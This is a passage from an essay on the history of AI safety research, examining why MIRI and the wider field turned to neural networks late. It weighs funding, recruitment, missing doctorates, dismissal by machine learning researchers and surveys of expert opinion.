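Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had this plan in 2016. Dai pointed to its stated plans from around 2013 and the lack of any clear retraction until much later. He also recalled Jessica Taylor telling him, at some point after 2016, that MIRI was looking for people to join a serious effort to reach general AI. Ngo suspects that Dai is overstating the case. He also argues that the plan would have failed gracefully, because its first step was to solve agent foundations rather than to spend a lot of money and computing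 power on systems that nobody understood. Dai's evidence for 2016 is mostly indirect, and the budget Soares described to Open Philanthropy was for research and prizes. But Dai doesn't need to be right about 2016 to weaken Ngo's argument, because MIRI could have seen a danger early and still had poor judgement about what to do next.

One commenter, an early contributor to agent foundations, described the field as an extremely enjoyable branch of mathematics and philosophy with little connection to the AI systems now being developed, and left it to others to decide whether it deserved funding.

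Even if Ngo is right about prestige, his argument doesn't help explain the delay. More money for MIRI in 2016 would probably have produced more agent foundations research, which is what Ngo wanted. The prestigious AI researchers of the time mostly worked on machine learning, so a funder who followed prestige would have led to earlier research on neural networks.

### Whether budget and agenda can be separated

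Another commenter blamed the field's dependence on one large funder. Ngo replied that the conflict between this funder's agenda and that of the field's founders mattered more than the number of funders. If Ngo is right, MIRI's income depended partly on its views, so its budget was not an independent cause of its choice of research.

Karnofsky's early objections to MIRI are a good example. Besides noting its lack of endorsements, he thought that advanced AI might be a tool that people would use much like other software, not an agent with goals of its own, and he complained that MIRI did not take this possibility seriously enough. The picture of AI as a goal-seeking agent, which is central to the framing explanation, therefore helped to put off a man who would later direct tens of millions of dollars into the field. Before 2015 MIRI had little money and did little work on neural networks. Its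 picture of AI contributed to both, so their occurring together does not show that the lack of money caused the neglect.

A small budget could also have strengthened an organization's belief in mathematics, since mathematics needs little beyond salaries and an organization with little money has a reason to prefer it. There isn't much sign of this at MIRI. It announced its machine learning agenda before it received Open Philanthropy's first grant, and the larger budget that Soares wanted was mainly for more researchers.

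According to Farquhar, technical spending rose by $3.71 million between 2014 and 2016, and about three quarters of the increase was at companies and universities that had spent nothing on it in 2014. The growth at universities came mostly from the Future of Life Institute's grants, and Farquhar describes the resulting research as very diverse. Donors could evidently get other kinds of safety research by funding other people. This supports the view that a large donor in 2012 could have shortened the delay if the donor had looked beyond the existing organizations. It is much weaker evidence that the same money would have changed what MIRI did.

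The AI safety field's early budgets now look tiny. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the 130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge* reports that the foundation's wealth is largely a 26 percent stake in OpenAI's business. That wealth is mostly on paper and is not a budget for AI safety. But the foundation recently gave $40.5 million to non-profits that work on civic engagement and workforce development, about six times what the whole AI safety field spent in 2016. The head of another foundation called the OpenAI Foundation's early grants "an embarrassingly small amount of money".

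## Mathematicians and philosophers working mostly outside universities

Many early AI safety researchers had studied mathematics or philosophy, and people tend to work on what they know, which may be why they wrote proofs and arguments instead of working on neural networks. They may have chosen decision theory because a mathematician could start on it without learning a new field. If so, the picture of AI as a utility maximizer explains less of the delay than it seems to.

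AI safety researchers may also have come late to deep learning because students had almost no way to take a doctorate in the subject before about 2016. Fields usually get their new researchers from doctoral programmes. Most people who worried about advanced AI had to teach themselves, and those who learned to train neural networks usually did so under supervisors with other interests.

### Where the early researchers came from

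The field recruited heavily from two blogs, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the formation of the community around them to between 2006 and 2009, when Yudkowsky was writing the Sequences, a long series of essays on rationality. The blogs' focus on how to reason well appealed to people who liked probability theory and philosophical puzzles, and to many programmers, but it gave specialists in neural networks no particular reason to read them.

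In March 2010 the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, held a workshop on decision theory. Yudkowsky, Wei Dai, Stuart Armstrong, Gary Drescher and about a dozen others attended, and the workshop led to a mailing list. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, much of the later progress on new decision theories came from that list, mostly from people the institute did not employ.

The institute's staff came from the same circle. Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director from 2011 to 2015, says in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* that he became a researcher there after a few months as an intern. In a question-and-answer session on Reddit, he called the institute "basically a math research institute plus an advocacy group". For most of its history up to then, the institute had spent more time on advocacy than on mathematics.

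That changed at the end of 2012. In its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), the Singularity Institute asked donors to support a shift from movement-building to research, and described a week of mathematics at its headquarters with Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. In 2013, 35 researchers attended five more MIRI workshops. Fifteen of them had doctorates: nine in mathematics, four in computer science, one in cognitive science, and one jointly in philosophy and computer science. Almost all the participants were under 30, and only three held a faculty post.

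MIRI gave no such breakdown for the 20 participants without doctorates, and they weren't all mathematicians. MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists at least five of the 35 as working at Google. So the participants included software engineers, though a job at Google in 2013 didn't necessarily involve neural networks.

The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford was closer to philosophy, Bostrom's own field, but Armstrong, who worked there, had a doctorate in mathematics. When the institute hosted a MIRI workshop in November 2013, it advertised a week on mathematical logic and probability theory.

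The table shows where eight researchers worked in 2013 and 2016. The information about their training comes mainly from MIRI's announcements and its *Our Team* page. The last three joined MIRI in 2017.

| Researcher | 2013 | 2016 | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | MIRI (its only full-time researcher) | MIRI | No degree listed; MIRI calls him a decision theorist |
| Benya Fallenstein | University of Bristol | MIRI | Bachelor's degree in mathematics |
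| Nate Soares | Google | MIRI | Experience as a software engineer |
| Andrew Critch | Center for Applied Rationality, which taught reasoning skills | MIRI | Doctorate in mathematics |
| Scott Garrabrant | – | MIRI | Doctorate in mathematics |
| Abram Demski | University of Southern California | University of Southern California | Doctoral study in computer science |
| Sam Eisenstat | – | University of California, Berkeley | Pure mathematics, plus work on deep learning at Google |
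| Marcello Herreshoff | Google | Google | Machine learning, learned during five years as a software engineer |

Of the people who were at MIRI by 2016, the table lists three mathematicians, a software engineer and Yudkowsky, but omits Jessica Taylor, the only machine learning practitioner on staff.

### What MIRI asked of recruits

The courses MIRI recommended to aspiring researchers were mostly mathematical. In January 2013, three months after AlexNet won its competition, MIRI's deputy director, Louie Helm, published *Course recommendations for Friendliness researchers* (Helm, 2013). "Friendliness" was MIRI's word for the property that would make an advanced AI safe. Helm recommended 22 university courses, using the University of California, Berkeley's catalogue as an example. Ten were in the mathematics department, including set theory, model theory and category theory. One was in machine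 learning and another in general AI, and Helm warned that the techniques in the AI course would not lead to general intelligence. Deep learning appeared only in the last line, as the final item in a list of further topics.

Helm wrote that he had once assumed making AI friendly was mainly a programming problem, but now saw it as mostly a mathematical one. A colleague added in the comments that many of the open problems were still philosophical. MIRI expected to turn them into mathematics and then solve them, so for the time being it wanted "great mathematicians" rather than great programmers.

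MIRI applied the same standard to its workshops. It invited anyone with "a strong mathematics background" to apply for the one in July 2013. Between June and the end of that year, it received 227 serious applications. That count excluded spam and applicants who were clearly incapable of mathematical research, so it might also have excluded a gifted engineer with no mathematics. MIRI considered 60 of the applicants promising, and 23 of those attended a workshop that year. The workshops did reach new people, since about half of the 23 had had little or no earlier contact with MIRI's researchers.

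In 2014 Nate Soares replaced Helm's list with the *MIRI Research Guide* (Soares, 2014), which dropped the courses on machine learning, algorithms and parallel computing. When a reader asked whether MIRI had changed its mind about their value, Soares replied that Helm had listed anything that seemed useful, whereas he had listed only what a newcomer needed to understand MIRI's current research. He added that it was "quite nice to know" what modern AI could do, but that this had little bearing on MIRI's open problems.

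Some readers thought this was a mistake. One of them, who was trying to build a general AI in his spare time, argued that real programs depend on simplifications, and a theory of safe AI is useless if those simplifications break its assumptions. Another, Kaj, imagined theorists wasting years on a research programme based on the idea that a rational agent maximizes expected utility, because they hadn't noticed that practical AI research had turned up a better account of decision-making. Soares agreed that knowledge of modern AI was an advantage, and an AI textbook went back on the list, near the bottom. He also said he would have liked MIRI to try several approaches at once, but it had only three researchers.

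The requirements changed when MIRI's plans did. Later versions of Soares's *A Guide to MIRI's Research* recommend an online course in machine learning and refer readers to the 2016 machine learning agenda. By March 2019 MIRI was also recruiting engineers, and it invited people with a background in computer science or software to apply even if they knew nothing about its research.

### The missing doctorate

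Someone who wanted to work on AI safety in 2011 had no obvious department to apply to or journal to write for. According to notes from Open Philanthropy (2011), Singularity Institute staff Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman were trying to bring the institute's ideas to academics "wherever they might fit and be able to get published". Only three of the 35 people at MIRI's workshops in 2013 were faculty members, so most interested students would have had to persuade a professor who had never worked on the subject to supervise them.

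Soares describes two routes to a job at MIRI. Newcomers could attend a workshop and get to know the researchers, or they could make progress on one of the open problems alone and post the result on MIRI's online forum. In 2015 MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality added a summer programme for people who wanted to learn the skills for AI alignment research (*Upcoming AMA with new MIRI Executive Director Nate Soares*). These routes were quick, but they led newcomers into the kind of work MIRI already did.

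A few people pursued AI safety through an ordinary university. Nick Hay had worked with Yudkowsky in the summer of 2006, and by 2014 he was working with Stuart Russell on approaches to safety that made more use of existing AI techniques. Soares mentioned occasionally meeting them to talk. Russell's centre at Berkeley opened about two years later.

By early 2017 the Berkeley centre and the Center for the Future of Intelligence were starting up, and Yoshua Bengio was planning a third centre. AI Impacts warned that the centres might be slow to hire, and urged the rest of the field to help them find and keep good people. It also expected that researchers trained on the Future of Life Institute's grants would soon be free to join them. In July 2018 interns from MIRI and the Berkeley centre met for a weekend workshop on open problems. Programmes such as SERI MATS, in which newcomers do safety research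 under experienced mentors, came later. Lisa Thiergart worked on machine learning in laboratories and start-ups, then spent eight months at SERI MATS before going on to manage research at MIRI.

Doctorates take much longer. If one takes five years, a student who joined the Berkeley centre in 2016 would have finished in 2021, by which time neural networks were probably already the field's main subject. Open Philanthropy later funded fellowships for doctoral students in AI, and a student who started in 2018 would have finished in 2023. A specialist who qualified in 2013 would have had to start in 2008, four years before AlexNet. Even if a supervisor and a grant had been available in the autumn of 2013, the first doctorate would have come in 2018.

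If AI safety had needed to train its own specialists from scratch, a delay of about six years would have been hard to avoid. That is within the likely range for how long it took before most of the field's work was on neural networks.

But the field didn't need to train researchers from scratch. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and DeepMind's safety team both date from 2016, before anyone could have taken a doctorate at the new centres. The people involved had learned their skills elsewhere. Doctoral students also publish papers long before they finish, and MIRI didn't insist on doctorates. It employed Fallenstein, who had a bachelor's degree, and invited 20 people without a doctorate to its workshops in 2013. The lack of a doctorate in AI safety better explains why the field grew slowly after 2016 than why it waited until then.

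A lack of laboratories probably did more harm than a lack of degrees. Soares taught himself enough mathematics from books to contribute at a MIRI workshop within a year. He probably could not have learned to train neural networks as easily on his own in 2013. Someone who misunderstands a logic textbook can often find the error by checking a proof, but a beginner whose network fails to learn may have no idea why, as Saurous's group at MIT had found. People who had to teach themselves therefore had some reason to choose mathematics, whatever they thought about agents and utility functions.

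### Did the people choose the agenda?

Most of MIRI's mathematicians arrived after its mathematical agenda, which counts against the explanation that MIRI worked on mathematics because it was full of mathematicians. Yudkowsky had been developing his decision theory since about 2005. Helm published his course list in January 2013, when MIRI had hardly any full-time researchers, and at the end of that year Yudkowsky was still the only one. The four researchers who joined next can't have caused MIRI to start looking for mathematicians. In March 2014 MIRI announced that it had hired Fallenstein and Soares, who had both attended its workshops. Critch became its fifth research fellow in September 2015, and MIRI's *September 2015 Newsletter* (2015) announced that Garrabrant would join later that year.

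Soares, the most telling case, was a software engineer at Google when he came across MIRI's work, and he studied much of Helm's list in time for the workshop in December 2013. He was a capable programmer willing to spend months learning whatever MIRI said was important, and MIRI told him to learn logic. If the list had been about neural networks, he would presumably have studied those, although he might have found them harder to learn alone.

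Other recruits already knew machine learning but came to do theory. MIRI (2017) announced that Eisenstat and Herreshoff were joining as researchers. Eisenstat had worked at Google on software that constructs deep learning models automatically, and went on to study logical uncertainty at MIRI. Herreshoff had also learned machine learning at Google, but his interests included logical uncertainty and agents that reason about themselves. Both could have done other work, so a lack of training doesn't explain their choice.

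The machine learning researchers who joined MIRI are weaker evidence than they look, though. MIRI attracted people who liked its research, so those who joined were bound to be unusually fond of theory. Staff pages wouldn't show anyone with the same training who looked at the agenda and went elsewhere, or who stayed away because their colleagues would have laughed at them.

The workshops are a better test, because the topic changed while many of the people stayed the same. MIRI held its first workshop on machine learning in August 2016, almost four years after its first on mathematics. Participants discussed, among other things, how to penalize an AI for side effects and how to stop it from pursuing a flawed measure of success too hard. Eight of the 11 participants came from outside MIRI, and at least five of those eight had already attended one of its workshops on logic, probability or decision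 theory. Two of the five, Janos Kramar and Jelena Luketina, were by then at the University of Montreal, a leading centre for deep learning. Some of the five may have learned machine learning only after their earlier visit. Even so, MIRI had not needed a new set of contacts to discuss the subject.

Several theorists also changed direction. Christiano attended the first workshop in 2012, which produced his work on probabilistic logic, and later moved to OpenAI. Jan Leike attended MIRI workshops on self-reflective agents in Oxford in 2013 and on decision theory in 2015, and later worked on neural networks at DeepMind. Starting in mathematics evidently did not prevent them from learning to work with networks, at least once there was a laboratory to join.

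The people did have an important influence on the agenda. MIRI used its three-week workshop in April 2013 to find out which of its open problems were most tractable and which researchers were most likely to contribute. The three problems that showed the most progress were all mathematical, and MIRI associated each approach with a different participant (Christiano, Patrick LaVictoire or Fallenstein). This was a sensible way to run a workshop, but a group chosen for its mathematics was likely to find the mathematical problems the most tractable. MIRI then wrote up those problems and used them to recruit the next group. After a few rounds of this, it would be hard to tell whether the agenda reflected what AI safety needed or what the participants were good at.

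The same process made it harder for MIRI to change course. When it announced its machine learning agenda in 2016, it had only Taylor's practical experience to draw on, and by November 2017 it listed her as independent. This lack of practitioners helps explain why MIRI found a second agenda difficult to pursue, though it can hardly explain the choice of agenda in 2013.

At MIRI, at least, the agenda seems to have shaped who became a researcher more than the researchers shaped it. The exception is Yudkowsky, who was there from the beginning. His interests and his picture of AI had developed together over more than a decade, and it is probably impossible to say which came first. The selection argument also doesn't show that the agenda came from thinking of AI as a utility maximizer. MIRI could have preferred mathematicians for another reason, such as a belief that safety requires proof.

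### The case for independence

Some people see the field's distance from universities as an advantage. Muehlhauser, who wrote MIRI's review of 2013, complained that universities load some of the world's best researchers with teaching, grant applications and committee work. MIRI could hire enough other staff to spare its researchers this work. At the end of 2013 it had one researcher and four other staff, and Muehlhauser thought having fewer would have been a mistake.

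A more important argument is that independence let people ask questions that academics considered silly. A doctoral student in 2005 who proposed a thesis on how to keep a superintelligent machine friendly would have struggled to find a supervisor, and might have found it even harder to get a job afterwards. Yudkowsky didn't need a supervisor. If the field had depended on universities taking an interest, it might have started much later, and then there would have been no AI safety researchers in 2012.

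Muehlhauser thought the gap between MIRI and universities was smaller than it looked. He had found related academic work for every open problem Yudkowsky had described, such as research by game theorists on cooperation between similar agents, or by computer scientists on how much autonomy to give a machine. MIRI could present much of its research as ordinary mathematics or economics, and academics could contribute without caring about AI safety. But he found that they tended to drift away from the problems that mattered for safety, and that most of the progress had come from people who kept safety in mind. Someone who wanted a paper in a mathematics journal could work on a very similar problem and produce nothing useful for safety.

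His observation supports having some researchers whose careers don't depend on journals, but it doesn't show that they had to work outside universities, because FHI asked the same unfashionable questions at Oxford. FHI is also evidence against blaming the delay on MIRI's isolation, since being at a top university did not lead FHI to work on neural networks any sooner.

Independence also had a disadvantage. Muehlhauser reported that the leading researchers he approached most often complained that MIRI's work was not formal enough, or not clear enough to be worth the effort of understanding it. In a university department, colleagues and referees would probably have made that complaint earlier and more often. Some might also have mentioned that computer vision researchers they knew were switching to neural networks. Independence let MIRI ignore academic trends, but the 2013 trend in machine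 learning was worth following, and MIRI could have hired someone to work on neural networks while remaining independent.

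## Dismissal by machine learning researchers and the cost of engaging

One explanation for the delay is that machine learning researchers wouldn't work on the dangers of advanced AI and made it embarrassing for their colleagues to do so, leaving the subject to people who had never trained a neural network. Even if MIRI had wanted to hire an expert on neural networks, it might have struggled to, because many of these experts thought its subject was silly.

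### What prominent researchers said

The best-known dismissal came from Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before he became chief scientist at Baidu, the Chinese search company. At a conference in March 2016, he said, "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars" (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*).

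Ng was making a point about timing, though his remark sounds like pure mockery. In a longer version, quoted in the forum post *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, he allowed that people might one day be dying of pollution on a crowded Mars, but said it was "just not productive to work on that right now". He had been blunter in a February 2015 interview, published as *The case against killer robots*, where he said he didn't see "any realistic path" from current work to the disasters that Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were warning about.

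Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, had a different objection. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quotes him saying that the popular dystopian picture "equates intelligence with autonomy". On this view, a program can be very good at solving problems without having goals of its own. Karnofsky's early idea that advanced AI might be a tool was much the same, so the objection wasn't limited to people who disliked the subject.

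Yann LeCun's doubts are about what the technology will be able to do. Richard Ngo cites him saying as late as 2024 that large language models "can not solve problems they haven't been trained on". Ngo counts this as part of the same resistance, though a person could believe it and still think a more capable kind of AI would be dangerous.

Less famous researchers seem to have had similar attitudes. When Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018, most of the researchers he met there thought the company's mission of building general AI was eccentric. Rahtz (2017), in *Truth in the ‘Killer Robots’ Angle?*, describes entering the field excited two years earlier and gradually becoming uneasy. He attributes the unease to economists, philosophers and the mass media, and doesn't mention other AI researchers.

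### What the surveys found

Researchers who give quotable interviews may not be typical, and surveys of their colleagues give a rather different impression. In the earliest relevant survey, from the early 1970s, Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists about the risk that intelligent machines would ultimately take over human affairs. About half of those who answered thought the risk was negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

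Michie's poll is described by Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, who ran a larger one in 2012 and 2013. Etzioni conducted his own in 2016, which AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* summarizes. The largest of the period was by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*

| | Müller and Bostrom | Etzioni | Grace and colleagues |
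|---|---|---|---|
| Date | November 2012 to 2013 | March 2016 | May and June 2016 |
| People invited | 549, in four groups | 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) | 1,634 authors from two leading machine learning conferences |
| Replies | 170 (31%) | 80 (41%) | 352 (21%) |
| Machines in question | Able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person | Much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field | Better and cheaper than human workers at every task |
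| Question about harm | Probabilities of five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad | None | Probabilities of the same five kinds of outcome |
| Chance of an extremely bad outcome | 18% (mean) | – | 5% (median) |

Müller and Bostrom's 18% figure for existential catastrophe is a poor guide to what machine learning researchers thought. The largest group in their survey, with 72 of the 170 replies, came from two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence, one that they organized and one that they hosted. That group gave an average probability of 24%, compared with 6% for members of a Greek professional association for AI and 8% for a group drawn from the 100 most cited authors in AI.

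Still, 8% is high for an outcome that was supposedly science fiction. The highly cited authors gave another 13% to an outcome that was bad on balance. Only 29 of them replied, and a few very worried people could have raised the average, but more than half gave the two bad outcomes a combined probability of at least 15%.

Some scornful recipients presumably didn't reply to Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and veteran critic of AI, told them it was biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom wrote personally to 28 others who hadn't responded and got three more answers, too few to show how the rest felt.

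Etzioni tried to refute Bostrom with better data. He asked the AAAI fellows one question: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. He published the results under a headline denying that experts saw superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity.

In their MIT Technology Review reply, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe pointed out that Etzioni hadn't asked anyone about a threat. He had assumed that anything more than 25 years away was beyond the foreseeable horizon and so couldn't worry people now. Russell was very worried, yet he had ticked "more than 25 years". By their reading, Etzioni could equally have announced that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable.

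Grace and colleagues asked about the danger much more directly. They showed respondents an excerpt from Russell's argument that people may be unable to predict or undo what happens when they give objectives to an optimizer more intelligent than themselves. They then asked whether Russell had identified an important problem and how valuable it was to work on it now.

| Is it an important problem? | | Value of working on it now, compared with other problems in the field | |
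|---|---|---|---|
| Not a real problem | 11% | Much less | 22% |
| Not important | 19% | Less | 41% |
| Moderately important | 31% | The same | 28% |
| Important | 34% | More | 7% |
| Among the most important in the field | 5% | Much more | 1.4% |

Seventy percent of respondents thought the problem at least moderately important, but 63% thought it less valuable to work on at the time than other problems, which is roughly Ng's position. AI Impacts, which helped run the survey, emphasizes the more favorable figures in its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). It reports "broad support" for the premises and conclusions of AI safety arguments, and notes that a third of respondents considered the problem at least as valuable to work on as others. Nearly half also wanted society to give more priority to reducing the risks of AI, and only about one in nine wanted less.

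The survey team had its own sympathies, since several members worked at FHI or AI Impacts and Open Philanthropy was among the funders. They left the topic out of the invitation to avoid attracting only like-minded people. Respondents had fewer citations on average than a sample of non-respondents (about 2,740 against 4,530) and fewer years in the field (8.6 against 11.1). Grace and colleagues call these differences small, but they matter somewhat more for the question of reputation, because senior people do the hiring. However, the senior researchers who answered Müller and Bostrom's survey were hardly complacent.

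Many researchers were irritated by how outsiders talked about the subject. AI Impacts asked about the most important misunderstandings of AI research. Of the 74 people who answered, 13 said others underestimated how far away general AI was at the current rate of progress. Eleven complained about the idea that AI would control people or come into conflict with them, and seven blamed fiction. Two thought people were expecting strong AI too late.

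### How ridicule could keep experts away

Ridicule can keep researchers away from a problem they privately think is important, even if nobody is punished for working on it. A doctoral student in 2013 who trained image networks and found MIRI's arguments plausible, for example, would have needed a supervisor to approve the topic, referees to accept her papers, and later a committee to hire her. If she had heard people like these laugh about killer robots, she might have chosen another topic and shared her worries only with friends. The next student, finding nobody respectable working on the problem, might then have concluded that there was probably nothing in it.

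Donors can reason the same way. Karnofsky later wrote that MIRI's "lack of impressive endorsements from people with relevant-seeming expertise" had been the most important data point about it. He was also influenced by how many people he spoke to found its views "wacky" and "silly".

This isn't a foolish way to judge a technical claim that one can't assess alone. How much the silence of experts should count depends on a ratio:

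P(no endorsements | the worry is sound) ÷ P(no endorsements | the worry is unsound)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sound worry would attract a prominent supporter 80% of the time and an unsound one 20% of the time. Silence then multiplies the odds that the worry is sound by 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. If ridicule deters three quarters of those endorsements, the chances fall to 20% and 5%. Silence now multiplies the odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.84, so the donor can infer almost nothing from it. Karnofsky's inference was reasonable only if experts had looked at the question and felt free to speak.

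He came to doubt the second condition himself. In a passage reproduced by the quotation site Quotewise, he writes that no academic field could be considered "the locus of relevant expertise" on the risks of advanced AI, because those risks didn't belong naturally to any branch of computer science. He called this conclusion a major update. It meant that the people whose endorsement he had been waiting for were experts on other subjects.

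Open Philanthropy still applied the same test after he had changed his mind about the danger. In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who worked on its AI grants, said one reason for not giving MIRI more money was that agent foundations had "not gained much support among AI researchers" and so was unlikely to draw new people into the field. Dewey may well have been right, but limiting funding for this reason also made it harder for agent foundations to win that support.

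The evidence that researchers were scornful is much stronger than the evidence that anyone's career suffered. Etzioni's article quoted an anonymous AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, an example of what a person might have feared. Etzioni apologized for using the quote in November 2016. But Bostrom was a philosopher with a bestselling book, and the experience of junior machine learning researchers would be more relevant here. Someone who quietly chose another thesis topic wouldn't have left a record, so the lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that there weren't any.

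The 2016 survey suggests that most researchers would have stayed away even without fearing for their reputations. The survey was confidential, and 63% still said the problem was less valuable to work on than others.

Fear could have mattered for the 8.4% of respondents who thought the problem more valuable than others. If the respondents were typical, that share would correspond to about 137 of the 1,634 authors. Some of the 137 may instead have lacked a job offer or a good idea for an experiment, or have been happy with what they were doing. But no company's safety team then had more than a handful of people, so recruiting even a tenth of the 137 would have made the field look very different.

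### Objections to the arguments themselves

Machine learning researchers also had good reasons to be unimpressed. They were used to settling disputes by experiment or proof, and for years safety researchers had no experiments on the systems they were worried about. Etzioni told Dafoe and Russell that scientists should assess statements about the risk of AI "based on data". MIRI had proofs, but they were about idealized reasoners, and the leading researchers Muehlhauser approached often found even that work not formal or clear enough.

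Ngo harshly criticizes the machine learning community but concedes part of this. He thinks many in the online community around Yudkowsky treated informal, abstract arguments as far more decisive than they were, partly because they believed their way of reasoning was superior to ordinary science. But he argues that machine learning's standards also led its researchers to neglect good questions within their own field. For example, reinforcement learning theorists long focused on problems small enough for a program to list every situation in a table, because those were the easiest to prove things about.

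The two groups also had trouble understanding each other. In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (2026), Ngo argues that they used different concepts, so a sentence that made sense to one group could sound confused to the other. His simplest example is giving an AI an instruction in ordinary language. In reinforcement learning at the time, the designer specified the goal through a reward function, which assigns a number to what the agent does. An instruction was at most another input. If someone asked whether a future AI would follow its instructions in the intended spirit, a specialist could reasonably answer that an agent has no instructions, only a reward.

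"Situational awareness", a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, was similarly awkward. The same was true of the distinction between outer alignment (whether the training score captures what the designers want) and inner alignment (whether the trained system ends up pursuing that). Ngo recalls that explaining such ideas was laborious and that the objections seemed extremely nitpicky. He puts this down partly to the difficulty of translation and partly to motivated reasoning, since a machine learning researcher who fully accepted the ideas might have had to rethink their career.

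An accusation of motivated reasoning is hard to prove. When Ngo found an objection nitpicky, the machine learning researcher who raised it may have been asking for a definition. He admits that such people were good at making safety researchers more precise and better read in the existing literature.

Ngo thinks safety researchers also wasted time translating their ideas for machine learning researchers, and sometimes confused themselves by doing so. One example he gives is "goal misgeneralization", the term for when a system learns the wrong goal in training and carries it into new situations. He objects that the term implies there is a well-defined correct way to generalize, when he thinks the real problem is that there isn't one. He also thinks less than he used to of his own paper restating the alignment problem for deep learning researchers. But he says Owain Evans may have benefited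 from putting an idea into machine learning terms, because it helped Evans and others do interesting experiments.

Language models have since made some of the strange concepts familiar. Ngo observes that machine learning researchers now talk freely about instructions and situational awareness, although he doubts that most could explain why a model follows instructions. LeCun is still not convinced that language models can reach human-level intelligence. Ngo's complaint in 2026 is mostly about safety researchers. He thinks many of them have become as attached to their own vague terms, such as "scheming", as machine learning researchers were to theirs in the 2010s. Several readers who work on these questions disagreed with him.

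### Whether dismissal kept safety researchers away from neural networks

Dismissal better explains why machine learning researchers stayed out of AI safety than why safety researchers stayed out of machine learning. Andrew Ng's dismissal of fears about killer robots didn't prevent anyone at MIRI from buying two graphics cards and downloading Theano, a deep learning library. Such contempt might even have given safety researchers a reason to learn deep learning, since critics who can train networks are harder to dismiss.

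The timing also fits this explanation poorly. Ng's and Etzioni's remarks date from 2015 and 2016, after Bostrom's book had made the subject famous. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came out in the same year as the Mars remark at the conference and Etzioni's poll, and DeepMind had already had a safety team for about two years when Ngo found its researchers so sceptical of the company's mission. In 2012 machine learning researchers were probably more indifferent than hostile, because many of them would never have heard of MIRI. Karnofsky's acquaintances were already calling its views silly, but he doesn't say how many of them worked on neural networks.

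The mismatch of concepts doesn't explain the early years very well either. Terms such as "inner alignment" came into use only near the end of the delay. In 2013, safety researchers mostly talked about maximizers, which were familiar to anyone who worked on reinforcement learning. Russell's argument is about a similar kind of agent, and most of the machine learning researchers who read the excerpt in 2016 thought it pointed to a real problem. So the two groups could have discussed the idea of AI as a maximizer.

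Hostility could still have prolonged the delay indirectly. Training networks was a craft that people learned from each other, as Saurous's group at MIT had found, and experts who think AI safety is absurd are less likely to teach that craft to safety researchers or apply for jobs in the field. If the profession had been friendlier, MIRI might have had more than one practitioner by 2016. If experts had endorsed the subject earlier, Karnofsky would probably have funded it earlier.

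All of this assumes that MIRI would have used the experts if it had had them. But Soares dropped machine learning from MIRI's reading list in 2014 because he thought it had little bearing on MIRI's problems, not because its practitioners were unfriendly or nobody would teach it.

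## Reasonable doubt that deep learning would lead to general AI

If Soares expected deep learning to stall, he had good reason to leave machine learning off MIRI's reading list in 2014. Findings about how an image network fails help with long-term safety only if future dangerous AI resembles an image network. Someone who thought general AI would probably run on undiscovered principles could sensibly work on something else and switch to neural networks if the evidence changed. On that account, the delay was reasonable, even though the prediction behind it turned out to be wrong.

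This defence depends on whether informed people in 2013 really doubted deep learning, and whether that doubt was why safety researchers stayed away. The later success of language models doesn't refute the defence, because nobody could have known about it then.

### What informed people expected

In 2008, four years before AlexNet, expecting much of neural networks took unusual confidence. One writer who followed them closely recalls that even Jürgen Schmidhuber, a tireless promoter of his laboratory's work, could point to little beyond success in a handwritten-digit contest. The writer already believed that neural networks would eventually work, because the human brain is one, but thought that success was very far off.

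A few people made bolder predictions. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted from the growth of computing power that machines would match people in about 40 years. Shane Legg, who went on to co-found DeepMind, expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s. He based this partly on the same trend and partly on discoveries in neuroscience, most of which turned out to matter little for AI.

AlexNet showed that networks could recognize objects, which is a long way from planning or reasoning. Even people who took networks seriously were cautious about vision itself. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) transcribes an October meeting in which Karnofsky, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt questioned Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser about MIRI's plans. Amodei asked the others to imagine that Google might build a visual system about as good as the human cortex, "maybe within 10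 or 20 years".

Experts also expected advanced AI to take a long time. Nearly all the AAAI fellows in Etzioni's 2016 poll put superintelligence more than 25 years away or ruled it out. A researcher who believed them could expect AI methods to change several times before then, which might make what she learned about the networks of 2016 obsolete. But the poll didn't ask about methods, so somebody who expected superintelligence in 40 years could still have expected it to be a neural network.

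Karnofsky took an early arrival more seriously, estimating in 2016 at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* quotes this estimate and complains that people worried about AI tended to publish low figures, and that Karnofsky had given only a lower bound.

Doubt was still normal in 2019, even at DeepMind, which had built AlphaGo. Richard Ngo recalls in *What just happened?* that Jan Leike argued in a presentation to DeepMind's safety team that year that general AI was about six years away. Leike's reasons were similar to those of people who thought existing methods would get most of the way to general AI with far more computing power. Ngo's impression is that almost nobody at DeepMind except Legg was sympathetic.

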